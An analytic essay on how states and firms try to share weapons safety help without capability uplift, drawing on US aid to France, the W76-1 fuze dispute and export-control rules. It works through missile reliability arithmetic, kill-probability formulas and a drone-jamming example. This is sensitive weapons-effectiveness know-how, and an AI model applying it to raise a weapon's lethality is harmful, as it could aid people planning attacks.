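# Separating safety assistance from capability uplift in restricted technology sharing

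## What safety-only sharing is and why states attempt it

States that hold a dangerous technology sometimes help another state make its own version safer or more reliable but refuse to help improve its performance. In March 1971 President Richard Nixon offered France this kind of help. The United States would help the French make their existing ballistic missiles more reliable but would not help them develop new ones, according to Burr's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011). The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971) ruled out help that would "provide France with a distinct new capability."

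Safety assistance is difficult to separate from capability uplift. A missile that works more often than it did last year is arguably a new capability, at least from the perspective of the state it targets.

In safety-only sharing, a state or firm (the donor) tries to give a recipient safety assistance without capability uplift, or with no more uplift than the donor intends. Safety assistance is technical help meant to prevent accidents, unauthorised use or malfunction. Capability uplift is an increase in what the recipient can do with the technology, compared with what it could have done without the help.

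### Safety, security, reliability and capability

A nail gun shows how these properties differ. Its capability is what it can do when it works, such as how long a nail it can drive, how hard a wood it can drive it into, and how many nails it can drive per minute. Its reliability is the share of trigger pulls that drive a nail. Most nail guns have a safety feature, a spring-loaded tip that blocks firing until the user presses it against the work, so that an accidental trigger pull does not send a nail across the room. A keyed lock that stops a thief or a child from using the tool provides security against unauthorised use.

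Now suppose a neighbour's nail gun keeps jamming and he asks for help. Clearing a jam puts his fingers near the muzzle, so a better magazine makes him safer. It also makes the gun more reliable, so he will finish more roofs in a month, which a competing roofer would call capability uplift. The lock comes closer to pure safety assistance, but it can fail in the locked position and leave the crew unable to use the gun. It can also make the owner confident enough to leave the gun on site overnight instead of taking it home.

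Weapons engineers distinguish safety from reliability. The US Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Surety*, treats reliability as the probability that a weapon will perform as its designers intended or as the military requires. It warns that safety, which concerns how things fail, is "not synonymous with reliability". A US warhead has to be reliable in "normal environments", meaning the conditions expected in storage, transport and wartime use. It has to be safe in those and also in "abnormal" ones, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a bullet impact, after which nobody expects it to work. Before the weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per accident in abnormal ones.

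A nuclear weapon that could never detonate would be safe but useless, so insiders speak of an "always/never" rule, under which the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Reliability measures address the first requirement and safety measures the second. Security measures protect against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, while use control measures permit authorised use and prevent or delay any other use.

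These categories overlap more than the definitions suggest. "Surety" covers safety, security and control, but the glossary of the Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020 [Revised]* (2020) also includes the assurance that a weapon will suffer no "degradation in performance at the target." A donor who promised help with surety in that sense would be promising help with reliability. The glossary also distinguishes an "alteration" from a "modification," which is close to the distinction donors look for. An alteration leaves a weapon's operational capability unchanged, while a modification changes it through a redesign that affects delivery, fuzing, ballistics or logistics. But American officials apply these terms to American weapons, whose designs they know in full, and a donor rarely knows that much about a recipient's weapons.

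Safety features can also reduce a weapon's performance, which gives a recipient a respectable reason to ask for more than safety. Insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by shock or heat, is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind, so the United States leaves it out of some warheads. A state could therefore fairly say that it needed a smaller warhead first, to make room for such features. France made a similar request in 1973. *Nuclear Cooperation with France* (Sonnenfeldt, 1973), a memorandum to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, enclosed a French list that included help in reducing the weight and size of warhead triggers, in order to harden them and to reach "autosafety", which apparently meant a trigger that is safe by its own design. Lighter triggers would also have helped a designer fit several warheads on one missile, which the same list asked about.

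### Two devices and a secrecy law

Two devices recur in the history of sharing nuclear weapon safety technology. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. It guards against unauthorized use, whether by thieves or a disobedient officer. An environmental sensing device, which the Department of Defense calls a trajectory sensing subsystem, guards mainly against accidents. It sits in the arming circuit and keeps the circuit from working until the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop. An accelerometer, for instance, can detect that a missile is in flight. The device works like the safety tip on a nail gun, which prevents the gun from firing unless the tip is pressed against a surface.

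In modern US warheads, the trajectory sensor works with a pair of switches called stronglinks, which separate the firing system from any source of electrical energy. Each stronglink responds only to its own pattern of long and short pulses. A person has to enter one pattern, which the weapon itself may not store. The other commonly comes from the sensor after it registers the expected flight. Engineers choose patterns that are unlikely to occur in nature, so a lightning strike that reaches the switches should lock them rather than open them.

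Neither device adds to a weapon's yield or range, so both seem ideal to share. The sensor is harder to share, though, because it has to match the flight of one particular delivery system. An adviser who helps to fit one will probably need to learn how the recipient's missile flies, and may reveal something about how the donor's missiles fly.

American law restricts the sharing of information about nuclear weapons safety. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* uses the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Formerly Restricted Data is information that the energy and defence departments have jointly removed from this category because it mainly concerns the military use of atomic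 weapons, including how to store them and keep them safe. Despite the name, limits on sending this information to other countries still apply, according to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data*. A foreign government therefore faces much the same legal barrier whether it asks how to store a bomb safely or how to build one.

### What donors want

The most obvious motive is self-protection, which applies even between states that are not friendly. A nuclear accident, or a launch that no government ordered, could harm people far beyond the country where it began and could start a war. RAND, in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), treats Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union over PALs as a case of a state making its competitor safer to protect itself, and sees a similar reason to engage China on artificial intelligence. *In Which Areas of Technical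 AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also starts from the premise that many of the risks are international by nature.

A donor may want to increase an ally's capability as well as its safety. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, Nixon and Kissinger assumed that a more effective French nuclear force would improve the American position against the Soviet Union. Kissinger wanted France to have a "good deterrent" and not to repeat American mistakes. The United States therefore wanted some uplift, and it limited its assistance to control how much France gained and how fast.

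Giving safety assistance also lets the donor learn about the recipient's weapons. A recipient that asks why its hydraulic systems fail, for example, reveals the failures to the donor. US officials welcomed talks on nuclear safety partly because they expected to learn about the French arsenal. During the missile talks of June 1971, the French took their American visitors to Bordeaux to see the production plant and the missiles.

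States may also share safety assistance to gain leverage over the recipient. Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger that the programme under discussion in 1973 would create "a degree of French dependence" and let Washington control the pace and volume of advice. France had left NATO's military structure in 1966, and McAuliffe, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (McAuliffe)*, recalled that the original aim had been to use French interest in such help as a "lever" to bring France back into a close defence relationship. It is less certain whether this worked. McAuliffe listed a settled financial claim, joint contingency plans with NATO's commander and plans for a wartime supply line across France, but conceded that these steps might have had nothing to do with the aid. He had found no joint planning on strategic nuclear forces, where he had most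 expected it.

Safety assistance also appeals to donors who want influence because it looks modest. Kissinger recommended the limited French package to Nixon as a "political gesture to Paris" that would not commit the United States to a major change in its nuclear policy towards other countries. Such a gesture can also keep experts in touch. RAND concludes from the PAL contacts that earlier engagement between specialists made cooperation easier once governments wanted it.

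### What donors fear

A donor helping a rival worries most that the help will make the rival stronger. RAND's advice on China is to consider avoiding technical matters altogether and to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. This is prudent, but it gives up any safety benefits that only technical help can bring. A donor may also worry about making an ally too capable. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, was willing to help France with missile reliability but doubtful about helping with star-tracker navigation, because it would bring the French closer to the accuracy needed to strike an opponent's forces.

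Donors also worry about exposing weaknesses in their own weapons. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Laird wrote that any decision to widen the aid had to take account of "the security and vulnerability of our own weapons systems." Someone who knows how to harden a warhead against an enemy's defences also knows what those defences would have to do to destroy it. Safety devices carry a milder form of the same risk. The Pentagon plan that Sonnenfeldt forwarded in 1973 let one official discuss specific safety devices with the French only to the extent that they would not be able to infer American approaches to warhead design.

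The last worry is how other countries would react. Other allies who heard of the aid might ask for the same. President John F. Kennedy had told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that American nuclear aid to France would make it significantly more likely that the Germans would eventually want a weapon of their own. By 1970 the United States had also just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and any transfer of weapon design information would have cast doubt on its good faith. Gerard Smith, who directed the US arms control agency, begged Kissinger not to help the French strategic programme at all, because he feared the effect on Germany and on arms talks with Moscow. Fears like these probably explain much of the secrecy around the French programme. That secrecy also means fewer people can notice when the help goes too far.

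### What recipients want and fear

Recipients mostly want to skip steps. French officials said repeatedly that American experience would save them "time and money", and Laird agreed in retrospect that it had. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) similarly describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that was "eager to learn."

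Few recipients have reason to limit their requests to safety. The first French request, in 1969, covered not only reliability but also star-tracker navigation and re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. By 1972 the French were asking about their next generation of missiles. These requests didn't require bad faith, because an engineer trying to make a missile work has no professional reason to separate questions about faults from questions about better designs.

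Some of the benefits a donor hopes for are risks to the recipient. The obvious risk is dependence on the donor, and French experience suggests that this fear was reasonable. After France and the United States quarrelled over the Middle East war of October 1973, an American attaché told the French defence minister, Robert Galley, that French policy was removing the political basis for the two countries' military understandings. At the end of 1974, a Pentagon official described the new topics that Galley had raised as "essentially dormant." Political disputes can also disrupt contacts between rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security, ten years after the two governments opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing (NTI, 2026). Experts still met there unofficially in July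 2026.

A recipient also has to describe its failures to get them fixed, which gives the donor a list of its weak points. Hardware raises a worse suspicion, because a state that installs a foreign-designed lock has to wonder whether the designer kept a second code or a way to disable the weapon from outside. This is plausible, since some American weapons carry a command disablement system that lets their own operators make a warhead useless without detonating it. Inspection helps only if the recipient understands the device well enough to find anything hidden in it, and a recipient with that much understanding has less need of the help.

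Because both sides want more from the exchange than safety, the wording of the limit matters a great deal. In May 1973 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, raised with his French counterpart the problem of distinguishing an improved missile from a next-generation one, using American submarine missiles as examples. The Polaris A2 was basically an improvement of the A1. The A3 was roughly that too, though its multiple warheads made it a borderline case. Poseidon, which could send its warheads to separate targets, was definitely a next-generation system, a successor with new performance. Foster could classify these missiles because he knew their designs and history, but he acknowledged that the Americans still did not know where the line fell for French missiles.

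Any donor that wants to share only safety assistance faces Foster's problem in some form. It has to work out where to draw the line between safety assistance and capability uplift, what will cross that line anyway through hardware, documents or informal conversation, and who can tell when something has crossed it.

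## How a reliability fix changes what a system can do

A missile that fails on its way to the target adds nothing to an attack, so making missiles more reliable has much the same effect as building more of them. This is true even when the repair leaves the missile's range and warhead unchanged and falls clearly on the permitted side of the line Foster was looking for. Repairs can also raise performance less directly, when the owner runs a sturdier part harder or a replacement part does more than the original.

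### Reliability multiplies numbers

If a country has 18 missiles and each has a 60% chance of working, it can expect 10.8 to arrive, ignoring enemy defences. If a donor helps fix bad valves and connectors, raising reliability to 85%, expected arrivals rise to 15.3. At the old reliability, the country would need 25.5 missiles to get that result, so the repairs have the same effect as adding 7.5 missiles.

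The gain is larger for a planner who wants to be confident of hitting particular targets. If missiles fail independently, the chance that all n fail is (1 − R)^n. For a 95% chance that at least one arrives, this must be at most 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R), rounded up. At a reliability of 0.60, n is 3.27 before rounding, so the planner needs four missiles per target. At 0.85 it is 1.58, so two are enough. The 18 missiles could therefore cover four targets before the repairs, with two missiles to spare, and nine afterwards.

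Because missiles come in whole numbers, a small gain in reliability can reduce the number needed per target, while a much larger gain may not. Under the same 95% standard, raising reliability from 0.76 to 0.78 cuts the number needed from three to two, which frees a third of the force. Raising it from 0.78 to 0.94 still leaves the number at two. *Evaluation of Terminally Guided Reentry Vehicle Effectiveness Against Undefended Hard Targets* (Auclair, 1982), a thesis by a US Air Force captain, describes similar bands of reliability within which the number needed stays the same. A donor can't tell whether its fix would reduce that number unless it knows how reliable the recipient's missiles already are, and few states would want to disclose that.

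The assumption that missiles fail independently is also weak. If they share a design fault, such as a seal that leaks in cold weather, all four missiles in a salvo may fail together, and adding a fifth doesn't help much. Finding such a fault is worth more than the formula implies, and an experienced outsider might do it in an afternoon.

American war planners also multiply by reliability. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which plans American nuclear operations. The instruction defines "damage expectancy", the probability of doing the desired damage to a target, as the probability of arrival times the probability of damage. The probability of arrival is the product of the weapon's reliability and its chances of surviving until launch, getting through defences and not hitting terrain on the way. A 10% relative increase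 in reliability therefore raises damage expectancy by 10%, whatever the values of the other factors.

### Margin can be spent

In engineering, a part's "margin" is the gap between the stress it can bear and the stress it meets in use. Many safety fixes work by widening this margin. The owner can then keep the extra margin or run the machine harder until the margin is as narrow as before.

In a jet engine, for example, burning fuel heats compressed air, and the hot gas drives a turbine on its way out. Hotter gas can give an engine of the same size more thrust, but the turbine blades spin in that gas under a heavy load, and the metal slowly stretches. At these temperatures, an increase of a few tens of degrees can halve a blade's life, so manufacturers put a lot of effort into heat-resistant alloys, ceramic coatings and tiny cooling passages inside the blades.

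A donor might teach a foreign engine plant to make a blade that stays 30 degrees cooler in the same gas. If the recipient's air force keeps its old engine settings, the blades last longer and fewer engines fail in flight, which is what the donor wanted. If the air force raises the gas temperature until the blades are as hot as they used to be, it gets more thrust at roughly the old failure rate. It could also keep the old settings in peacetime and raise the temperature in a war, and it can make this choice years after the donor's engineers have left.

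American export rules class maintenance know-how for some aircraft engine parts with design know-how. *Significant items*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export certain "hot section" technology for commercial aircraft engines to any country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The hot section is the part of the engine that burns the fuel and the turbine behind it. The rule covers technology for "development, production or overhaul", so a company that only wants to overhaul engines it already owns may need a licence for the know-how. Officials decide case by case, considering the destination, the user, the technology, its use and any assurances against diversion.

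This special treatment has a military origin. According to BIS's *Significant Items; Hot Section Technology* (2003), the technology was on the US Munitions List and came under "enhanced control" when it moved to the Commerce Department's list. In fiscal year 2006, BIS extended the same control from technology for some hollow fan blade designs to technology for all hollow fan blades, which sit at the cool front of the engine.

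A missile designer who doesn't trust an engine to burn evenly has to carry spare propellant as a margin. Once the engine burns predictably, the designer can use some of that propellant for extra range, or leave it out and carry a heavier payload.

### Replacement parts bring new functions

Factories stop making old parts, and an engineer who has to replace one seldom wants to copy it exactly. The best example is a dispute over the W76, an American warhead that entered service on submarine missiles in 1978, although the dispute involves no foreign recipient. A refurbishment programme turned the W76 into the W76-1 and extended its service life from 20 years to 60, according to a fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2019), which maintains US warheads. One of the new parts was the arming, fuzing and firing system, which controls when the warhead detonates.

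Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, argued that the new fuze had transformed what the warhead could do. A nuclear explosion will destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, if it occurs anywhere inside a dome-shaped space above and around the target. The old fuze could detonate the warhead only at a height fixed in advance, so a warhead on a slightly long path could pass through the dome and explode beyond it.

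The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up, before air resistance has slowed it much. A warhead that is higher than expected will land long, so the fuze sets it off earlier, while it is still inside the dome. Warheads that fall short are harder to compensate for, because they may hit the ground before they reach the dome. Planners therefore move the aim point slightly beyond the target, which turns most short shots into long ones.

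Kristensen and colleagues calculated that one warhead with the new fuze has about an 86% chance of destroying a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch, compared with roughly 50% for the old fuze. Three old warheads aimed at the same silo would do about as well as one new one, since 1 − 0.5³ is 0.875. They therefore concluded that the fuze had tripled the killing power of the force, even though the missile was no more accurate than before. They also estimated that all US submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets by 2017, up from only about 20% a decade earlier.

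"Tripled" is right only for a planner who would otherwise send three warheads at one silo. If every warhead goes to a different silo, the expected number of silos destroyed rises by about 70%. The gain also depends on silo hardness. Against a 2,000 psi target, which Kristensen and colleagues consider typical of nearly all hardened targets, the new fuze raises the probability of destruction from 0.83 to 0.99. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder 2024) puts the likely maximum hardness of Russian silos at 1,500 psi and, using a formula that ignores burst height, calculates that the W76-1 has a 0.89 probability of destroying such a silo. If that is right, the new fuze could add at most 11 percentage points.

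NNSA says the W76-1 "does not provide new military capabilities." Physics Today's *Did a warhead’s refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) reported that an agency source stood by this, although a spokesperson declined to comment on the article by Kristensen and colleagues. The British defence ministry, whose submarine missiles use the same system, said in 2016 that the old part was "becoming obsolete" and that the warhead's destructive power was unchanged.

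Other American officials had been much more open. Pentagon budget papers for fiscal year 2016 described the new fuze as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability." In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programme, wrote that the Navy would get a significant improvement "just by changing the fuze". The Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze Big Effect* quotes an Energy Department plan from the same year, which said the new fuze was meant to let the W76 benefit from its missile's accuracy. Kristensen and colleagues explain that the United States had a military reason to want this, because it expected to retire its main silo-destroying missile under an arms treaty and the Navy had only 400 of the larger W88 warheads that could do the same job.

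The choice of words mattered because the Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to give American nuclear weapons new military capabilities. NNSA's claim is defensible if "new" means new to the American arsenal, since the W88 could already destroy silos, but hard to defend if it means something the warhead receiving the fuze could not do before, or could do only half as well. In the Defense Department's terms, a fuze that changes the warhead this much is a modification, not an alteration.

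NNSA repeated its claim in the 2019 fact sheet, after production had finished. It has presented the Mk4B reentry body, a later change to the W76, as part of "ensuring the reliability" of US strategic weapons. Land-based missiles are also getting new fuzes, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* reports that the replacement fuze for their W87 warheads entered full-rate production in 2024.

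A donor that supplied replacement parts to another state would find this argument harder to settle. American officials had complete information about the W76 and still described the same part in conflicting ways. The donor could try to avoid the problem by copying the recipient's old part exactly, but then it would have to manufacture obsolete electronics that nobody else wants.

### Which help to withhold

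The textbook formula for the chance of destroying a target with one warhead shows why reliability and accuracy behave so differently:

P = R × [1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)]

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the target. CEP (circular error probable) is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. Snyder gives the part in square brackets, and Auclair multiplies it by the reliability R. The formula assumes that shots scatter around the aim point in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. The chance of missing by more than a distance r is then 0.5^((r/CEP)²), which is one half when r equals the CEP.

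Reliability is outside the brackets, so P rises in proportion to it. Accuracy is squared inside the exponent, so its effect depends heavily on how accurate the missile already is. The table shows these effects for a hypothetical warhead with a lethal radius of 100 metres and a starting reliability of 0.60.

| CEP at the start | Chance of destroying the target | After raising reliability to 0.85 | After halving the CEP instead |
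|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 2.5% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 m | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| 50 m | 56% | 80% | 60% |

For the inaccurate missile in the top row, better guidance nearly quadruples the chance of destroying the target, while the reliability fix raises it by about 40%. For the accurate missile in the bottom row, better guidance makes almost no difference, and reliability matters far more. Auclair found the same pattern when calculating how many missiles it would take to destroy 80% of a hundred hardened targets. For a missile with three warheads and a CEP of about 62 metres, raising reliability from 0.665 to 0.735 cut the number from 59 to 50. A similar proportional improvement in accuracy cut it only from 56 to 53.

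A donor that is willing to let an ally threaten cities but not silos should therefore give reliability help and withhold guidance, at least while the ally's missiles are inaccurate. The United States did roughly this when it refused France precision guidance. The policy works because the lethal radius against a city is so large that even an inaccurate missile lands within it. For the same reason, a state that worries about its own cities should not help a rival make its missiles more reliable. That help would greatly increase the threat to those cities, while better guidance would add little.

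There is a limit to how much reliability help can improve a missile force. If its missiles work 60% of the time, raising that to 100% would increase the number that work by two thirds, so a donor that knows the starting figure can calculate the worst case. By contrast, guidance help can multiply an inaccurate missile's chance of destroying a silo many times over.

Fuzes belong with guidance in this scheme, though a donor might be tempted to class them as warhead maintenance. In the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes describes, the probability of damage depends on burst height as well as accuracy and yield. The W76-1 shows how close fuzes and guidance are. Raising the chance of destroying a silo from 50% to 86% through accuracy alone would, by the textbook formula, have required cutting the CEP from about 100 metres to about 59.

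Reliability still limits what a better fuze can achieve. The figures from Kristensen and colleagues apply only to warheads that arrive. If 15 in every 100 fail on the way, the chance of destroying a 2,000 psi target is about 0.84 with the new fuze and 0.71 with the old one. Two warheads with the new fuze then match three with the old one, which is much less than a threefold gain.

### Fixes that add little capability

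Some safety assistance barely changes any of these quantities. Suppose the country with 18 missiles keeps six of them in a depot that has a 1% chance of burning down each year. If a donor pays for fire-resistant storage that removes this risk, the country avoids losing an average of 0.06 missiles a year, whereas the reliability fix added 4.5 expected arrivals at once. But the storage may be worth far more to the people who live near the depot.

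Fire-resistant storage is easy to separate from capability mainly because it protects the weapon while nobody is trying to use it. It doesn't improve a missile's range, accuracy or chance of working after launch, and the recipient can't give up some of the added fire protection to get more range. Guards, fences and better record-keeping are similar. A donor can advise on all of these without learning how the recipient's weapon works or revealing how its own weapons work. Much of the advice is already common in civilian industry, and the donor gives away very little if the recipient could have hired a fire-safety consultant to provide it.

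Even these measures can raise capability if they go far enough. A storage building that resists fire may also resist bombs, and a guard force that can stop thieves may be able to stop commandos. Both would improve the weapon's chance of surviving until launch, which is one of the factors in Strategic Command's probability of arrival. A donor can limit this by designing the building to withstand a fuel fire but not an air raid. Money is harder to control, because if the recipient would have paid for guards anyway, a donor that pays for them frees the same sum for missiles. The recipient may also deploy its weapons more boldly once it thinks they are safe.

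Safety devices inside the weapon are harder to separate from its capability than anything in the depot, though for some the difference is small. A PAL that works perfectly adds nothing to the chance of destroying a target. Strategic Command treats unlocking a PAL as part of its command procedures, which it measures separately from weapon reliability. But the lock still has to connect to the rest of the weapon. According to Physics Today, the assembly that disables the safety mechanisms in the W76-1 also times the detonation and sends the firing signals. An adviser who helped another state with the safety functions of such an assembly would probably have to discuss its other functions too.

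## How rules permit repair and forbid improvement

A donor that wants to help with safety but not capability has to turn the difference into a rule that an official or a company lawyer can apply. The rule can test what the help is applied to, its effect, the type of information shared, the amount of help, or its purpose. Most rules combine several of these tests.

A software patch for a drone shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose a donor has sold a neighbour a small reconnaissance drone that finds its position from satellite signals. When the drone loses the signals, such as behind a hill, its navigation program receives an empty value it can't handle. The program stops working, which makes the drone crash. The donor's engineers write a patch that lets the program keep navigating with the drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes, which track its movement from the last known position.

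The patch corrects a real defect and makes people on the ground safer. But an enemy can also make the signals drop out by broadcasting noise on the satellites' frequencies (jamming). A jammer could bring down the unpatched drone, whereas the patched drone flies on, though it gradually loses track of its position. A constant accelerometer error b causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, this error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The patched drone can therefore cross a narrow jammed strip and still photograph the right building.

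### Only what the recipient already has

The simplest limit restricts help to systems that the recipient already fields. American export rules for civilian and dual-use goods set such a limit in the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, a licence exception that lets a firm export without applying for a licence if it meets the stated conditions. A firm may send a bug fix only for software that it lawfully exported, and only to the customer who received the original.

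The rules for military goods are similar. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for training and military service*, an American firm needs no special agreement to train a foreign customer in the basic operation and maintenance of weapons the customer lawfully received. The firm does need one to teach the more advanced work that armed forces do in workshops and depots.

The drone patch passes this test because the donor lawfully sold the drone and the recipient already flies it. An official can confirm both facts from sales records without understanding the software. But the test doesn't depend on what the patch does, and it doesn't stop the recipient's engineers from copying the fix to their next drone if that drone runs similar software.

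The test also becomes hard to apply when a recipient improves a system in steps, as Foster found with the Polaris missiles. The licence exception avoids this difficulty in one narrow case. A firm that has already sent technical documents to a customer may send revised copies, but only if they concern the "identical item" and the revisions are "solely editorial". This rule is easy to enforce but permits little more than minor corrections to the text.

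### No new capability

A limit by effect restricts assistance according to what the recipient will be able to do afterwards. Nixon's 1971 ban on giving France a "distinct new capability" was one such limit. The American rule on bug fixes contains another, which according to the eCFR says an update may not "enhance the functional capacities of the original software."

Whether the drone patch counts as an improvement depends on the point of comparison. If the manual promised that the drone could fly through gaps in the satellite signal, the patch only makes the software do what the seller advertised. But compared with what the software actually did, the patch adds a function. An exporter would presumably prefer the first comparison, but the second better measures capability uplift because it captures what the drone can newly do against enemy jamming. If the recipient's own programmers would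 have found the bug in a month, though, the donor has given them only a month's advantage.

The military rules in the Code of Federal Regulations exempt a wider range of maintenance on unclassified American equipment for customers in NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden. Firms may overhaul the equipment and replace defective parts one for one, but they may not make any change that "enhances the performance or capability of the defense article." They may make improvements "only in the reliability or maintainability" of the equipment, such as a longer average time between failures.

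This rule treats reliability as separate from capability, which is wrong for a missile force. Its wording would classify a repair as maintenance even if it added as much capability as extra missiles would. The exemption prevents this by excluding the hot sections of gas turbines and anything on the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among states to restrict missile exports. The general rule works tolerably well mainly because these exclusions remove the hardest cases.

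The word "only" would lead a cautious official to refuse the drone patch, because the patch lets the drone fly under jamming as well as lengthening the time between failures. The question wouldn't arise for a larger drone that can fly 300 kilometres or more, because drones with that range are listed in the missile annex.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) sets a much broader limit based on the effect of assistance. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states undertake not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The article makes no exception for safety. It also bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient.

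The ban on assistance depends on the recipient's legal status. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France did so in 1960, so this part of Article I didn't prevent the United States from helping it. India first tested in 1974, so the treaty still classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though it has nuclear weapons.

The phrase "in any way" is hard to apply, because most nuclear trade could help a weapons programme indirectly. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni, 2006), a report for Congress, described the concern that India could use more of its own uranium for weapons if it could buy foreign uranium for its power stations. If that counts as assistance, a nuclear-weapon state can hardly sell reactor fuel to India, but if it doesn't, a donor can give the weapons programme a good deal of indirect help.

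### No design information

American nuclear law relies heavily on the type of information to limit what can be shared. Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the president authorise sharing Restricted Data on civilian reactors, "health and safety" and several other subjects, but not data on the design or fabrication of atomic weapons. Advice on protecting plutonium workers from radiation could therefore qualify, but an explanation of how to stop a warhead from detonating in a fire probably couldn't, because much of the answer depends on how the warhead is built.

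In 1958 Congress added a way to share atomic weapon data with close allies. The recipient must contribute substantially to mutual defence under an international arrangement and must already have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The data must also be "necessary to improve its atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability."

That last condition makes uplift a requirement, which is the opposite of what a donor interested only in safety would want. An official who wanted to share the design of a safety device with an ally would have to certify that it would improve the ally's ability to design, develop or build weapons. The requirement has some logic, because a safer weapon is in one sense better designed, but certifying this would be awkward for a government that had told everyone else it was only preventing accidents.

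Another route, added in 1994, doesn't require a defence relationship, so the United States could in principle use it with a rival. It covers data needed to control and account for weapons and weapon materials, to verify a treaty, or to set standards for classifying such data. The president must find that the sharing serves the security of both countries and poses no unreasonable risk to that security. The list doesn't include preventing an accidental detonation. The phrase "control of" atomic weapons appears next to "accounting for" them, which suggests keeping track of weapons more than locking them, though a lawyer might argue that a PAL supports such control. Like the other routes, this one requires a formal agreement for cooperation.

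A firm that uses the maintenance exemption for close allies also may not hand over source code, design methodology, engineering analysis or manufacturing know-how. The ban on engineering analysis matters most after an accident, when the owner wants to know why the machine failed. This is why licensing became a central issue when American firms reviewed Chinese rocket failures in the 1990s.

Under an information test, the donor can send the drone patch as a compiled file, which the drone's computer can run but people find hard to read. It can't send the source code, or a memorandum on how to combine satellite and accelerometer readings. The drone flies through jamming equally well whether the recipient gets the compiled file or the source code, so the test doesn't reduce the immediate gain. It does limit the next-generation system, because a recipient with only the compiled file will find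 it harder to write good navigation software for a different aircraft. An object test has no such effect, so a donor worried about future designs has good reason to use both tests.

### No more than the repair needs

Export controls often limit how much technology can be shared. About forty states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which isn't legally binding. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) includes a General Technology Note, which members carry over into their own laws. The version published by Global Affairs Canada exempts technology that is "the minimum necessary for the installation, operation, maintenance (checking) or repair" of goods that are uncontrolled or already cleared for export by a government. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) uses the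 same formula.

The American version is narrower. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the "minimum necessary" excludes technology for development or production and includes know-how about use only as far as "safe and efficient use" requires. Because this covers efficiency as well as safety, advice on getting more working hours out of a machine tool could qualify even if the tool was never dangerous.

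The bureau also withholds the exception from a few kinds of repair technology, including those for radar-absorbing materials, some composite structures and propellers designed to run quietly under water. Even the minimum information needed for these repairs would reveal too much, because someone who can properly restore a radar-absorbing coating has learned a good part of how to make one.

Under a quantity test, the drone's engineers must ask how little would fix the defect. The smallest patch that stops the crashes would let the drone fly on its own sensors for up to a minute, while the error is still about 18 metres, and then land. This would prevent most of the accidents but be of little use for photographing something under jamming. A strict reading of "minimum necessary" therefore permits the landing patch and forbids the full patch, which would let the drone continue its mission.

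The recipient could reasonably complain that an enemy with a jammer could now collect its drones intact. If it held the source code, it could fix this by changing the limit from one minute to an hour. The American exception reduces the risk of such changes for software that operates exported equipment. It requires the software to be the minimum necessary and the exporter to supply it as compiled object code.

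The exporter usually decides what the minimum is, because a licence exception requires no application, and a firm that wants to keep a customer happy has a reason to set it generously. The rule on sales material is somewhat clearer. A firm may send technical data with a bid, but not data so detailed that the customer "could reduce the technology to production." How much detail is too much still depends on the customer's skill, since an experienced manufacturer can work from a much rougher drawing than a novice can.

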